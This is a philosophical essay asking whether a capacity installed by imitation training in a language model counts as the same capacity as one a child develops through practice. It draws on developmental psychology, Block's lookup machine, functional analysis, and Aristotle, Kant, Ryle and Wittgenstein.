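# Does a capacity trained in by imitation count as the same capacity as one developed through learning?

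## The question and three ways a source could matter

A six-year-old tells a friend whose cat has died, "I'm sorry. I know you loved her." A man types to a language model that his own cat has died, and it produces the same two sentences. (A language model is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text and usually trained further after that.) The child has spent several years trying to cheer people up, and has sometimes seen that she made things worse. Engineers trained the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people, some of whom were consoling each other. Both seem able to console. Do they have the same capacity, or does the model merely produce the words that usually go with it? This is a modern form of an older philosophical question about whether the way a creature acquired an ability affects which ability it is.

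A capacity is a standing power to do something. It can exist while nobody is using it, so even when the child is asleep, she still has the capacity to console people. The source of a capacity is the process by which its possessor came to have it. The source is a developmental history if the possessor's own practice, errors and corrections built the capacity up over time. An installed capacity came from outside, through a designer who built it in, a surgeon who implanted it, or a body of training data that supplied it. An installed capacity can be better or worse than a practised one; a pocket calculator, for example, multiplies better than most people.

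"Can console" is still too vague to compare a child with a machine. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, asks that any claim about a capacity specify who or what has it, when, for which family of tasks, from which inputs and with which resources. The model's task might be to find words that suit a loss someone has described, or to work out unprompted that a person is upset. Psychologists who study children also have to choose which task they mean. *Early empathy development*, a comparison of infants in Uganda and the UK, counted pats, strokes, hugs, the gift of a toy and exclamations such as "Ouch!" as comforting, and by that measure found it rare at 9 months. *A construct divided*, a review of work on helping, sharing and comforting, sets a stricter standard for mature comforting, which requires the child to understand what caused the distress as well as notice it. People who disagree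 about whether the model can console may have different tasks in mind.

### Two routes to the same words

Carpendale and Wallbridge (2023), in *From action to ethics*, describe two moments in the development of comforting. A boy of 10 months, nursing, saw his mother massage his father's sore back, so he stopped, sat up and began to rub it too. Carpendale and Wallbridge think he was joining in, and find it very unlikely that he understood this as comforting. A girl of two and a half found her mother unwell on the couch, told her not to worry, promised to help her feel better and fetched her a toy. On their account, children get from the first kind of act to the second by taking part in family routines and learning to anticipate how their behaviour will make other people, and themselves, feel. The two anecdotes show what a developmental history of consoling would have to contain, but they cannot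 establish that account, and Carpendale and Wallbridge call for more observation of comforting in ordinary family life.

The model's route begins with imitation training, which means adjusting a system so that its outputs come closer to recorded examples of someone else's behaviour. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, set out the procedure. Suppose the recorded text contains the child's sentence, "I know you loved her." The network receives the words as far as "you" and returns a probability for every item in its vocabulary. (The items are tokens, which may be whole words or fragments; whole words will do here.) Say that "loved" gets 0.25 and the rest goes to "miss", "are" and thousands of others. The error at this position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded next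 word:

error = −ln p(recorded next word)

A probability of 0.25 gives an error of 1.39. A program averages such errors over a batch of text and calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each of the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) would reduce the average. It then moves every weight a little in that direction. Training repeats this process, called gradient descent, over the whole collection of text. If the network later gives "loved" a probability of 0.5 in the same place, the error has fallen to 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero.

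The formula gives credit only for the recorded word. "I know you miss her" might have consoled the friend just as well, but the formula doesn't measure that or whether anybody felt better. Whatever the network predicts, training continues from the recorded text, a practice that Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. The network therefore never has to continue from its own mistakes at this stage, though it must do so in use, when each word it generates becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next.

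A second stage, instruction tuning, applies the same measure of error to requests paired with correct responses, so it is also imitation training. In training by reward, which engineers call reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer and receives a score for how good it was, but the score does not specify which words the model should have written. The weights then shift to make better answers more probable. This is a form of learning from consequences, in which behaviour changes because of the results of earlier behaviour.

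Current models receive both kinds of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, credits the model to work on pre-training (the next-word stage), reinforcement learning and alignment. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning. Some of those preferences come from people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions paid workers who choose between answers. The text for imitation is not all written by people, either. OpenAI generated part of the data with its own earlier models, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). So when such an assistant writes a condolence, it is hard to attribute the words to imitation alone. A purer example of imitation has to come from a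 model that has been through only the next-word stage.

### Why imitation and learning are not opposites

Children also learn by a mix of imitation and exploration. The 10-month-old boy was copying. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, point out that a toddler with a new toy may explore it at random or may imitate another child. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that people also pick up many of their ways of reasoning by imitating others, and can use a shortcut without understanding the principle behind it. If learning a capacity by imitation disqualified it, much of what people learn in ordinary education would not count either.

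Engineers call imitation training "learning". Dupoux and colleagues class next-word prediction as learning from observation, in the same family as an infant's gradual tuning to the sounds of its native language between 6 and 12 months. They also hold that AI models learn essentially nothing once deployed, and that current AI has "outsourced" learning to human experts, who collect the data, choose the measure of error and decide the order of training. The claim about deployed models needs a qualification, because Jurafsky and Martin describe in-context learning, in which a few worked examples in the prompt improve a model's performance without changing its weights. Training can count as learning and still be outsourced, because the network changes in response to data, which is one thing people mean by learning, while somebody else runs the process, which makes people hesitate to call it the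 network's own.

That hesitation points to two differences that the contrast between imitation and learning does not separate. One is whether the change aims at matching an example or bringing about a result. The other is whether the change comes from the learner's own activity or from outside. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, finds a closely related pair of differences between supervised and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the feedback contains the correct output, and the system's output does not affect its next input. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward, and the system's output helps determine its next input. Butlin notes that next-word training is very like supervised learning in both respects. Because the two differences so often occur together in machines, they are easy to mistake for one.

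Elsewhere they are easy to separate. A pianist who plays along with a recording, hears where she falls short and repeats the bar is aiming at an example, but she improves through her own practice. A newborn's grasping reflex is the reverse case, because results shaped it over many generations of ancestors and the newborn has not practised it. A toddler learning to walk is aiming at a result and learns by trying and falling. Dupoux and colleagues observe that toddlers do not begin by copying how adults walk; they roll and crawl first. A language model at the next-word stage has an example as its target and is changed from outside. When the same model is trained by reward, its own answers can supply the material, although people still choose the prompts, the scoring and when to stop.

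So imitation alone does not make a capacity an installed one. The pianist imitates, and she has a full developmental history. Next-word training is different because the learner both has an example as its target and does almost nothing that could go wrong and have consequences.

The amount of data further complicates the comparison. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) contrasts children, who depend on constant interaction with other speakers and hear at most a few thousand words a day, with models whose training text would fill the greatest public libraries. The paper concludes that language models are for now a poor model of human language, which may be right. But even with equal amounts of data, the child would still learn through conversation and the model by matching existing text. A difference in behaviour between them could come from the amount of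 data, the model's lack of a body or the design of its network, and none of these is a difference between imitation and practice.

### Constitutive, causal and evidential claims

Someone who says the model's condolence is not real because of where it came from could be making any of three claims, and each needs a different kind of support.

The constitutive claim is that having a certain source is part of what it is to have the capacity. Butlin, drawing on the philosopher Fred Dretske, makes a claim of this type about agency. He argues that a system trained by supervised learning to copy an agent's every move would still not be an agent, because it would lack the right history. No test of present behaviour could refute this, since the dispute is over what agency is.

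The causal claim is that different sources tend to produce different inner organisation and different behaviour in new cases. For instance, a child who learned to console by seeing how people responded might fall silent beside a friend who wants to be left alone, while a model trained to imitate condolences might keep offering them. Whether anything like this happens is a question for experiments. It can't be settled by the popular argument that a model trained only to predict the next word must be crude inside. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, reply that evolution's goals are as simple as staying alive and reproducing, yet they led to friendship and the defence of territory. This reply removes a bad reason for the causal claim but leaves the claim open, since a model's inner processing could be elaborate and still be quite unlike a child's. Wu is similarly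 cautious, holding that receiving the product of someone else's thinking does not guarantee the abilities that went into it, and that the product's outside origin does not show that the recipient lacks them.

The evidential claim is that knowing the source changes what an observer can infer from behaviour. The child's "I know you loved her" is decent evidence that she has noticed what the cat meant to her friend. The same words from a model fitted to many condolences are weaker evidence of anything similar, because the training could have produced them whether or not the model had noticed any such thing. Philosophers who develop this worry speak of mimicry, which is displaying a feature because an observer takes that feature, in the thing copied, as a sign of something further. The evidential claim leaves open whether the model has what the child has.

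People who accept one of these claims often slide into the others, but each could be true while the other two were false.

The constitutive claim could be true while the causal and evidential claims are false. Suppose that practice is part of what "skill" means, and that a surgeon could implant piano playing so exactly that neither the patient's brain nor any performance, now or later, differed from a trained pianist's. The patient would lack the skill, yet the causal claim would be false. A listener who discovered her history would learn to withhold the word "skill", but would learn nothing new about what goes on in her head or how she will play tomorrow. Withholding the word follows from the constitutive claim by itself, so the evidential claim is separate only if it concerns the possessor's present organisation and future behaviour.

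Swimming illustrates the causal claim alone. Self-taught and coached swimmers may well move differently and cope differently in surf, but nobody doubts that both can swim. If all these differences are visible, a lifeguard who has watched a swimmer in the pool and in the sea would gain nothing more by asking who taught the swimmer.

The evidential claim can be true on its own because evidence depends on what the observer knows. Suppose a teacher discounts a pupil's full marks in algebra after discovering that he had the answer sheet beforehand. Suppose also that, unknown to her, every pupil who gets the sheet ends up working through the problems and grasps algebra exactly as well as the others, in the same way. The source then made no difference to the pupil's internal workings or outward performance, but the teacher was still right to discount the marks. An observer of a language model is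 in a similar position. She can know a fair amount about the text it was trained on, but Keller and Eisenmann report that the methods for looking inside so far explain only a narrow range of what training produced there.

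## What makes two capacities the same

Rosa has memorised the products of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so when someone asks for 27 × 32, she recalls 864. Tom has memorised only the products of single digits, and he works out 864 using the digit-by-digit procedure that schools teach. They give the same answer to every two-digit question, but only Tom can work out that 127 × 32 is 4,064, because Rosa doesn't know a procedure for multiplying.

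Whether two capacities are the same depends on the standard of sameness. They are the same by a behavioural standard if they produce the same answers to the same questions, by a process standard if the same internal process produces those answers, and by a historical standard if they came about in the same way. The constitutive claim needs a historical standard, but the causal claim doesn't, because it treats source and process as separate.

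### What the capacity does

The behavioural standard fits a common view of capacities. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, a paper on explanation in psychology, Cummins treats a capacity as a complex disposition. Salt is soluble if it would dissolve when put in water, and a system can multiply if, given two numerals, it would return the numeral for their product. By this standard, Rosa and Tom share a capacity for two-digit multiplication but differ in their capacity for multiplication in general, which is why Wu wants any claim about a capacity to name its task.

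Some capacities are harder to specify than multiplication. Cummins points out that intelligent chess can't be defined by a single list of which move to make in each position, since good players choose different moves in the same position and one player may choose differently on different days. Consoling a friend is surely more like chess. To compare a child and a language model by what they do, an observer must first decide which of many possible replies count as the same achievement.

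A wrong answer does not settle what someone can do. Suppose Tom is tired, forgets to carry a 1 and says that 27 × 32 is 854. He can still multiply. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, researchers call the underlying capacity competence and its expression on a particular occasion performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook on language models that act as well as write, gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a language model that can't answer in the format a test requires may still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), which assesses arguments against crediting language models with minds, discusses models that miscount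 the letter r in "strawberry". Such a model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake resembles poor eyesight more than an inability to count.

Success can also be misleading evidence of a capacity. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on his own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. Perhaps the tutor reuses questions and the student has memorised the answers. Rosa is in much the same position once the examiner moves on to three-digit numbers. Her failure on 127 × 32 is a limit of competence, because sleep, paper and extra time would not help her, though they would correct Tom's slip.

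However, an observer has to look beyond behaviour to draw that distinction. Tom would also fail on numbers with a million digits, since he would give up or die before finishing. We would still naturally say that he could multiply them given enough time, because his procedure would still apply. Block makes the same point about conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Anyone who credits people with an unlimited capacity to converse, setting aside boredom, forgetting and death, has begun to theorise about the mechanisms inside them. A behavioural standard for competence therefore already relies partly on the process standard.

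### How the capacity works

Block's 1981 paper contains a well-known argument for looking inside a system. He argues against the view that conversational intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says, by describing a machine that has this capacity but contains only recordings. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation that could be typed within an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. (To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might give the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.) A judge then types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

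Block imagines a machine that a judge could not catch out with any typed question. He says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If he is right, two systems could say the same things in every possible conversation and only one be intelligent, because they process information differently. He calls this doctrine psychologism.

Nobody could build Block's machine. He roughly estimates that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words, so at 100 sentences an hour there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible hour-long conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine need only be conceivable, because he is using it to refute a claim about what intelligence is. The reply seems right, but it limits what the example can prove about real systems. Even Rosa's table would need 810,000 entries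 for three-digit numbers and 81 million for four-digit ones. A computer of ordinary size that can handle a wide range of questions nobody listed cannot be working from a table alone. It might combine a smaller table with a bag of tricks, as Block suggests a more practical version of his machine could, but we would need evidence about the particular computer to show that it does.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Rosa's case makes this view appealing, because a three-digit question reveals the gap in her ability without anyone looking inside her head. Block's machine has no such gap during the hour-long conversation it is built for. A judge could ask for a longer conversation, but Block replies that the programmers could prepare for any given length, and that people can't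 converse for ever either.

Block holds that the machine lacks intelligence because it looks its replies up, not because of where they came from. If engineers equipped a machine with ways to learn and solve problems, he argues, its intelligence would be its own, just as a person's intelligence is no less hers because her parents did a great deal to produce it. He allows that the recordings could conceivably have come into existence without programmers, but says this would not make the machine any more intelligent.

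Block allows that intelligent beings may work in different ways. He imagines Martians who trade with people, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists then discover that the Martians process information quite differently from people. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are therefore not intelligent. The process standard thus has a strict form, which requires the same process, and a lenient form, which only rules out certain processes. Block defends the lenient form. He admits that he can't say much about what his machine lacks, beyond a "richness" of processing that may have to do with applying general principles.

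Cummins supplies one way to say more. His functional analysis explains a capacity by breaking it into simpler capacities and showing how their organised exercise adds up to the whole. On an assembly line, for instance, each worker performs an easy task and the line turns out a complicated product. Cummins also mentions 27 × 32, which Tom would work out like this:

- 2 × 7 = 14, so he writes 4 and carries 1; 2 × 2 = 4, plus 1 makes 5. The first row is 54.
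- 3 × 7 = 21, so he writes 1 and carries 2; 3 × 2 = 6, plus 2 makes 8. This row is 81, which he shifts one place to make 810.
- He adds the columns: 4 + 0 = 4, 5 + 1 = 6, and 8. The answer is 864.

Tom multiplies by following steps in a set order, each a sum or product of single digits. Rosa's capacity also has parts, 8,100 in all, but each is a fragment of what she can do, such as saying "864" when someone asks for 27 × 32. Cummins holds that an analysis is more interesting as an explanation when the parts are much less sophisticated than the whole, differ from it in kind, and are organised in a complex way. By those measures, there is a good deal to explain in Tom's capacity and very little in Rosa's. This difference may be some of the richness Block was looking for.

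Cummins does, however, allow that two systems can have the same capacity even if they use different processes. He compares two machines that can multiply, one by the school procedure and the other by repeated addition. The second takes about twice as long over 24 × N as over 12 × N, while the first slows down only when the multiplier gains a digit. Cummins calls such by-products of the procedure incidental effects, and he notes that psychologists can use them to choose between rival models of one capacity. Timing Rosa and Tom might well reveal a similar difference, even on two-digit questions. But timing could also mislead, as with a machine Cummins imagines that calculates how long repeated addition would have taken and times its answers accordingly.

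### Why the capacity is there

Functional analysis concerns what a part contributes now. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed an account of function in 1973 that concerns why the part is there at all. *Functional explanation* gives his formula. The function of an item I is F if:

(a) I is there because it does F, and  
(b) F is a result of I's being there.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, so both effects meet condition (b). Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because they made a noise, so only pumping meets condition (a). *Functional explanation* objects that condition (a) is too weak to exclude all mere effects. For example, suppose a fallen branch blocks a lane, so nobody drives down the lane, and so nobody clears the branch away. The branch is still there because it blocks the lane, which meets condition (a), and the lane is blocked because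 the branch is there, which meets condition (b), but blocking the lane is not the branch's function.

Wright was defining functions, so getting a historical standard of sameness from his formula requires a further claim: two capacities are the same only if they are there for the same reason. This standard gives odd results for the multipliers. If Rosa and Tom have both kept up their methods because right answers won them praise, her table and his procedure have the same function, although they work quite differently. If Tom's brother learned and kept up the same procedure to please a grandmother who liked neat columns of figures, his procedure has a different function from Tom's, although the steps are identical.

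History can therefore mean at least two things. Wright's formula is about why an item persists, while the dispute over imitation is mostly about where the item came from. A copied item can still persist because it works.

### Four multipliers

Rosa learned her table from a printed sheet, and Tom copied his procedure from a teacher's worked examples. Two more people complete the set.

Karl practised multiplying two-digit numbers on a quiz machine that responds only with "higher", "lower" or "right". The products lie between 100 and 9,801, so he needs at most 14 guesses per question if he halves the remaining range each time. He remembered every right answer and never looked for a pattern. Ines laid out 32 rows of 27 counters, noticed that she could find the totals for 30 rows and 2 rows separately and add them, and worked out the rest of the procedure from there.

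| Source | Inner process: table in memory | Inner process: procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | Rosa: answers 27 × 32, has no answer to 127 × 32 | Tom: answers both |
| Discovered | Karl: answers 27 × 32, has no answer to 127 × 32 | Ines: answers both |

Karl learned from consequences, through guesses, errors and corrections, but away from the quiz machine he is as helpless as Rosa is with a three-digit number. Tom only imitated his teacher, yet he can multiply numbers that the teacher never wrote on the board. Knowing who has a procedure is enough to predict who will manage 127 × 32, and also knowing who copied would not improve the prediction.

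The four cases show that source and process can vary independently, but not how often they do. Perhaps most people who copy answers end up like Rosa and most who experiment end up like Ines, which is the sort of tendency the causal claim describes. Source may also affect other abilities. If Tom forgot why he shifts the second row by one place, he might be stuck, whereas Ines could work it out again with her counters. But that is a difference in what they now understand, and a good teacher could have given Tom the same understanding.

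Under a historical standard that separates copying from discovery, Tom and Ines have different capacities. Few people would accept this about multiplication, since almost everybody who can multiply copied the procedure from someone. The example doesn't refute Butlin's argument that a system needs the right history to be an agent, because agency might depend on history in a way that arithmetic does not.

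### How finely to divide capacities

Even setting history aside, an observer has to choose how much two capacities can differ and still count as the same. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem and illustrate it with belief. People usually feel some discomfort when they meet evidence against what they believe. On a very fine-grained account, that discomfort is part of what belief is, so something that stored and used information without ever feeling such discomfort might have no beliefs. By the same reasoning, an unusually placid person would have none either. On a very coarse-grained account, anything that can make simple assertions or choose between actions according to context has beliefs, including simple chatbots and chess computers.

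Multiplication has the same problem. If multiplying meant following Tom's exact steps, someone who works out 27 × 32 in her head as 27 × 30 plus 27 × 2 would not be multiplying, and neither would people whose schools taught a different layout. But if right answers to two-digit questions were enough, Rosa could multiply, and so could any device that stored her table.

Grzankowski and colleagues think the hard part is distinguishing the features that make a state what it is from those that merely accompany it in humans, and that the answer depends on one's theory of the state. For multiplication, a reasonable test is whether the capacity extends, by whatever method, to numbers its possessor has not met before. This test excludes Rosa and Karl and admits every normal method. Nobody has an equally good test for consoling or believing, and the tests people favour are likely to reflect what they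 already think about machines.

Human lapses make the line even harder to draw. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often answer "two", without noticing that it was Noah's Ark. Smaller and earlier language models often gave the same answer. Grzankowski and colleagues also describe models that kept giving the stock answer to an old riddle, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, even after someone had changed the story so that this answer no longer fitted. Both mistakes look like Rosa's method, in which a familiar question calls up a stored reply. Nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't reason, so an isolated failure of this kind shouldn't count for much against a machine.

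### Can imitation amount to reasoning?

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* applies a behavioural standard to language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. It treats reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and argues that this can be "purely behavioral". A model imitates the way people think aloud: it tries a line of thought, continues from what it has written, finds a mistake and corrects it. If this leads to solutions it did not have before, on this view it has reasoned. The paper concedes that the result is brittle, that one wrong step can spoil everything after it, and that the process lacks understanding and is fundamentally unlike fuller human reasoning. It claims that simulated reasoning is one part of what people do when they reason.

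"Imitation" here could describe how the models behave or how they were trained, and the paper's case is stronger for behaviour. The paper says these models were trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so they do not show that imitation training alone is enough for reasoning. They are better evidence that something can solve problems without understanding them, but only if the models do lack understanding, which the paper largely assumes.

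The usual reply is that matching results may come from different processes. If a model writes that 27 × 2 is 54, 27 × 30 is 810 and the sum is 864, it appears to be doing what Tom does, but the written steps may not show how it reached the answer. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* itself cites work by Pfau and colleagues (2024) in which a model did equally well when meaningless filler replaced its written reasoning, but could not do the task when it had neither.

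Van Duijn and colleagues collect further cases. Vafa and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on Manhattan taxi rides that could predict the next turn almost perfectly. When the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, performance collapsed, and the street map they reconstructed from the predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) found models that correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it in ways that no person who could define it would. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that models do arithmetic with what they call a bag of heuristics, many small mechanisms that each handle a narrow pattern of numbers. Such a model is like neither Rosa nor Tom, because it has more than a list of answers but no single procedure that covers every case.

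These findings count against inferring a process from a good score. They don't show that a different process is always worse, and Block's Martian example illustrates why it need not be. The taxi models' flaws showed in their behaviour on detours, so a behavioural standard with a wide enough range of questions would also have detected them.

Block also imagines a computer that no question could distinguish from you. It starts from the position and velocity of every particle in your body and calculates what your fingers will type, so it replies exactly as you would while doing philosophy. In Block's opinion, the computer is only calculating the paths of particles to mimic someone doing philosophy, not doing philosophy itself. The argument of *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* supports the opposite view, since the computer would solve whatever problems you would solve. A defender of that view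 can grant that the computer is calculating the paths of particles but deny that this rules out doing philosophy, because a complete description of the cells in Tom's brain would not mention multiplication either.

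## Drill, imitation and training in Aristotle, Kant, Ryle and Wittgenstein

Philosophers have often written about the pupil who produces the right words or moves but still lacks something. His case supports the constitutive claim if what he lacks is the right history, but if he lacks something in the present, his history matters only as a cause or as evidence. An examiner could discover a present lack by asking him enough questions, or perhaps by looking inside his head, but she would need his school records to discover a lack in his history.

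### Right words without knowledge

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (trans. W. D. Ross, 1908) that people acquire virtues much as they acquire crafts. They become builders by building, lyre-players by playing the lyre, and just by doing just acts. He then raises the objection that someone who does just acts would seem to be just already, as someone who writes grammatically would seem to know grammar. He replies that this is false even of grammar, because a person can produce something grammatical by chance or at another's suggestion. To be a grammarian, a person has to produce it "in accordance with the grammatical knowledge in himself".

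A schoolboy might write a faultless Greek sentence while a friend whispers it to him. The knowledge behind the sentence is the friend's. Once the whispering stops, the boy is stuck, and an examiner could find this out without asking about his childhood. The whispering is in the past by the time anyone reads the sentence, but how one sentence was produced is a different matter from how a capacity was acquired. The friend presumably got his grammar from somebody too, perhaps by copying out sentences for years, and nothing in Aristotle's reply counts this against him.

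In a later passage, Aristotle describes pupils whose lack of knowledge is harder to detect. He is explaining how people can act against what they know, as when someone in a rage does what he knows to be wrong. Such a person may still talk knowledgeably, but this proves nothing, since people in that condition can recite scientific proofs and the verses of the philosopher Empedocles. Beginners in a science likewise string its phrases together without yet knowing it, because the science has to become part of them, and that takes time.

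A drunk geometer and a beginner may say the same words, but only the geometer has knowledge of geometry to recover when he sobers up. Aristotle says that a man overcome by passion regains his knowledge in the same way as someone who has been drunk or asleep. In Chomsky's terms, the drunk's failure is one of performance, while the beginner's is one of competence. Aristotle's remark that learning takes time is more naturally read as a point about how fast people learn than as a requirement that knowledge have a certain history. A pupil who had thoroughly absorbed the science after a week would know it no less well than someone who had taken longer.

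Aristotle sets more conditions for virtue than for craft. The goodness of a craft's product lies in the product itself, so a sound wall is good whatever the builder's motives. An act is just or temperate in the full sense only if the agent knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchangeable character. Consoling a friend could be treated as a craft, which needs words that suit the loss, or as a virtue, which also needs the right motive and a settled character.

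Aristotle says that these further conditions result from often doing just and temperate acts, and that without such acts nobody would have even a prospect of becoming good. He also says that the habits people form in youth make "all the difference". But the conditions themselves describe the agent at the time he acts. Aristotle doesn't say what we should think of someone who met all of them without having practised, because he doesn't think that happens.

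### When someone disputes a definition

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787), Immanuel Kant imagines an imitator who has learned the whole system of Christian Wolff, an influential German philosopher of the previous generation. Kant calls him a plaster cast of a living human being. He can recite all the principles, explanations and proofs, but he knows and judges only as much as he has been given. If someone disputes one of his definitions, he doesn't know where to find another.

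Wolff defined philosophy as the science of possible things, insofar as they can be. Suppose somebody objects that this would make geometry a branch of philosophy, since geometers also study what is possible. The pupil can repeat the definition, along with Wolff's answer to the objection if he gave one. But if Wolff never considered the objection, the pupil can't tell whether to defend the definition, revise it or give it up, because he never knew what it was supposed to achieve.

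Some of Kant's wording is about how the pupil acquired his knowledge. It did not arise from reason in him, and he formed his mind on someone else's. Kant calls such knowledge "historical" because it extends only as far as what the person took in from experience, a story or a lesson. But he adds that knowledge is rational in a person only when he draws it from principles of reason, which can also lead him to criticize and even reject what he has learned. A source in this sense is something the pupil can draw on now, however he first acquired his knowledge. If he began tomorrow to rework Wolff's definitions from principles he understood, Kant's complaint would no longer apply to him, even though his schooling would be unchanged.

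Kant's remarks on mathematics fit this reading. He thinks a pupil can have rational knowledge of mathematics learned from a teacher, because both teacher and pupil can get that knowledge only from principles of reason. So being taught does not by itself make the pupil a plaster cast. Kant may be too hopeful about mathematics, since Rosa has only her memorised table.

His test must include objections that the pupil hasn't prepared for, or the pupil could pass by memorizing more answers. The test also suits theories better than other accomplishments, since few of the many people who tell good jokes could replace a definition of a joke that someone had disputed.

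### Drill and training

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) argues against the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then obeying it. A wit makes jokes but can't state the rules by which he makes them. People can also consult rules stupidly, as when someone recalls a recipe while another person is drowning. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of consulting a rule, that earlier act would need another before it, and nobody could begin. Ryle concludes that what separates sensible operations from silly ones is "not their parentage but their procedure".

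The parentage Ryle dismisses is a thought that supposedly comes just before the act, not years of schooling. His argument leaves open whether a skill requires a certain upbringing.

Ryle also denies that good results are enough to make a performance intelligent. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but we don't call either of them intelligent. An intelligent agent applies standards as well as meeting them, and so is ready to detect and correct lapses, repeat and improve on successes, and learn from other people's examples. A soldier who hits the bull's eye through skill can get close again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and can advise his neighbour on what allowance to make. A chess player avoids forbidden moves and protests when his opponent makes one, even if he has forgotten how to state the rules. A drunk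 who stumbles on a brilliant move probably wouldn't repeat it in the same position or applaud it in someone else's game, and he couldn't describe the threat to his king.

These marks are all in the present, if the present includes what someone would do on other occasions. Ryle mentions the soldier's past record, but he treats it as one of many pieces of evidence for whether the soldier can shoot, along with his later shots, his excuses and his advice.

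Ryle includes profiting from examples among the marks of intelligence, which makes one sort of imitation a sign of it. By his standard, it is to Tom's credit that he could learn to multiply from his teacher's worked examples.

Ryle gives the past a larger role in his account of how people acquire habits and skills. Drill uses repetition to make a response automatic, which is how recruits learn to slope arms and children learn the alphabet. Training includes plenty of drill, but the teacher also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement. In his lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), Ryle had already said that a recruit who learns to shoot and read maps becomes "a judge of his own performance", unlike the seal. He also complained that translators had spoiled Aristotle's account of character with the word "habituation", since in his view Aristotle was describing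 how people learn to behave wisely, which is not a matter of drill.

Ryle also distinguishes habit, in which each performance is a replica of the one before, from skill, in which earlier performances modify later ones. His example of skill is a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, who "is still learning" as he makes tests, avoids repeating his mistakes and keeps any new trick that works.

Ryle therefore sorts capacities in two ways, by how people acquire them and by how they operate, and he expects both to give the same result. In people they mostly agree, but they don't have to. Karl found his products by guessing on a quiz machine, without being drilled, and still ended up with something very like a habit. A recruit whose sergeant only drilled him might start to notice why his rifle slips and correct it, and Ryle's description of skill would then fit him.

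One of Ryle's own examples shows that how someone acquired knowledge doesn't settle whether he still has it. A man once worked out the distance from Oxford to Henley for himself and put it in a list that he can still recite. But if he hears how far Nettlebed is from Henley, he can't say how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle says that the man no longer knows the distance from Oxford to Henley, because he has only "museum-possession" of the fact, and knowledge requires "workshop-possession", the ability to use it.

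Next-word training looks more like drill than like training in Ryle's sense, since it imposes repetition and does not appeal to the learner's judgement. This doesn't prove that it produces only habits, because a model's reply to a new sentence need not be a replica of anything. A deployed model does less well on the requirement to be still learning, since it learns little beyond what it picks up within a single conversation. But it isn't clear how much this requirement should count. If a pianist could no longer form lasting memories and didn't improve from one week to the next, but still heard her wrong notes and recovered in the following bar, most of us would say that she can play.

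### When a pupil begins to read

Ludwig Wittgenstein drew a similar distinction in the *Blue Book*, notes that he dictated to students at Cambridge in 1933–34. Suppose someone teaches a child the word "yellow" by pointing at yellow things. The teaching may be a drill that causes her to pick out a yellow ball on request, which Wittgenstein compares to installing an electrical connection between a switch and a bulb. Or it may supply a rule that she then uses, in the sense that an expression of the rule is part of what she does. She might hold the ball against a colour chart.

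He illustrates the difference with a pupil who sees the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and writes 1, 4, 9, 16 underneath. These answers agree with the rule for squaring, n². They also agree with any number of other rules, for example:

n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

The added product is zero for each of the first four numbers, so both rules give the same answers. For 5, the first rule gives 25 and the second gives 49. So the pupil's four answers can't show which rule he was using. But if he wrote down the algebraic rule for squaring and worked from it, that rule was involved in his calculation in a way no other rule was.

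For Wittgenstein, teaching that works like wiring is a cause of what the pupil does later, and it is only a hypothesis that the pupil needed it. He thinks it conceivable that someone could understand and obey words without having been taught the language, though he admits that this sounds paradoxical. He says that a rule supplied by a teacher does not act at a distance, and it interests him only so far as it is involved when the pupil applies it.

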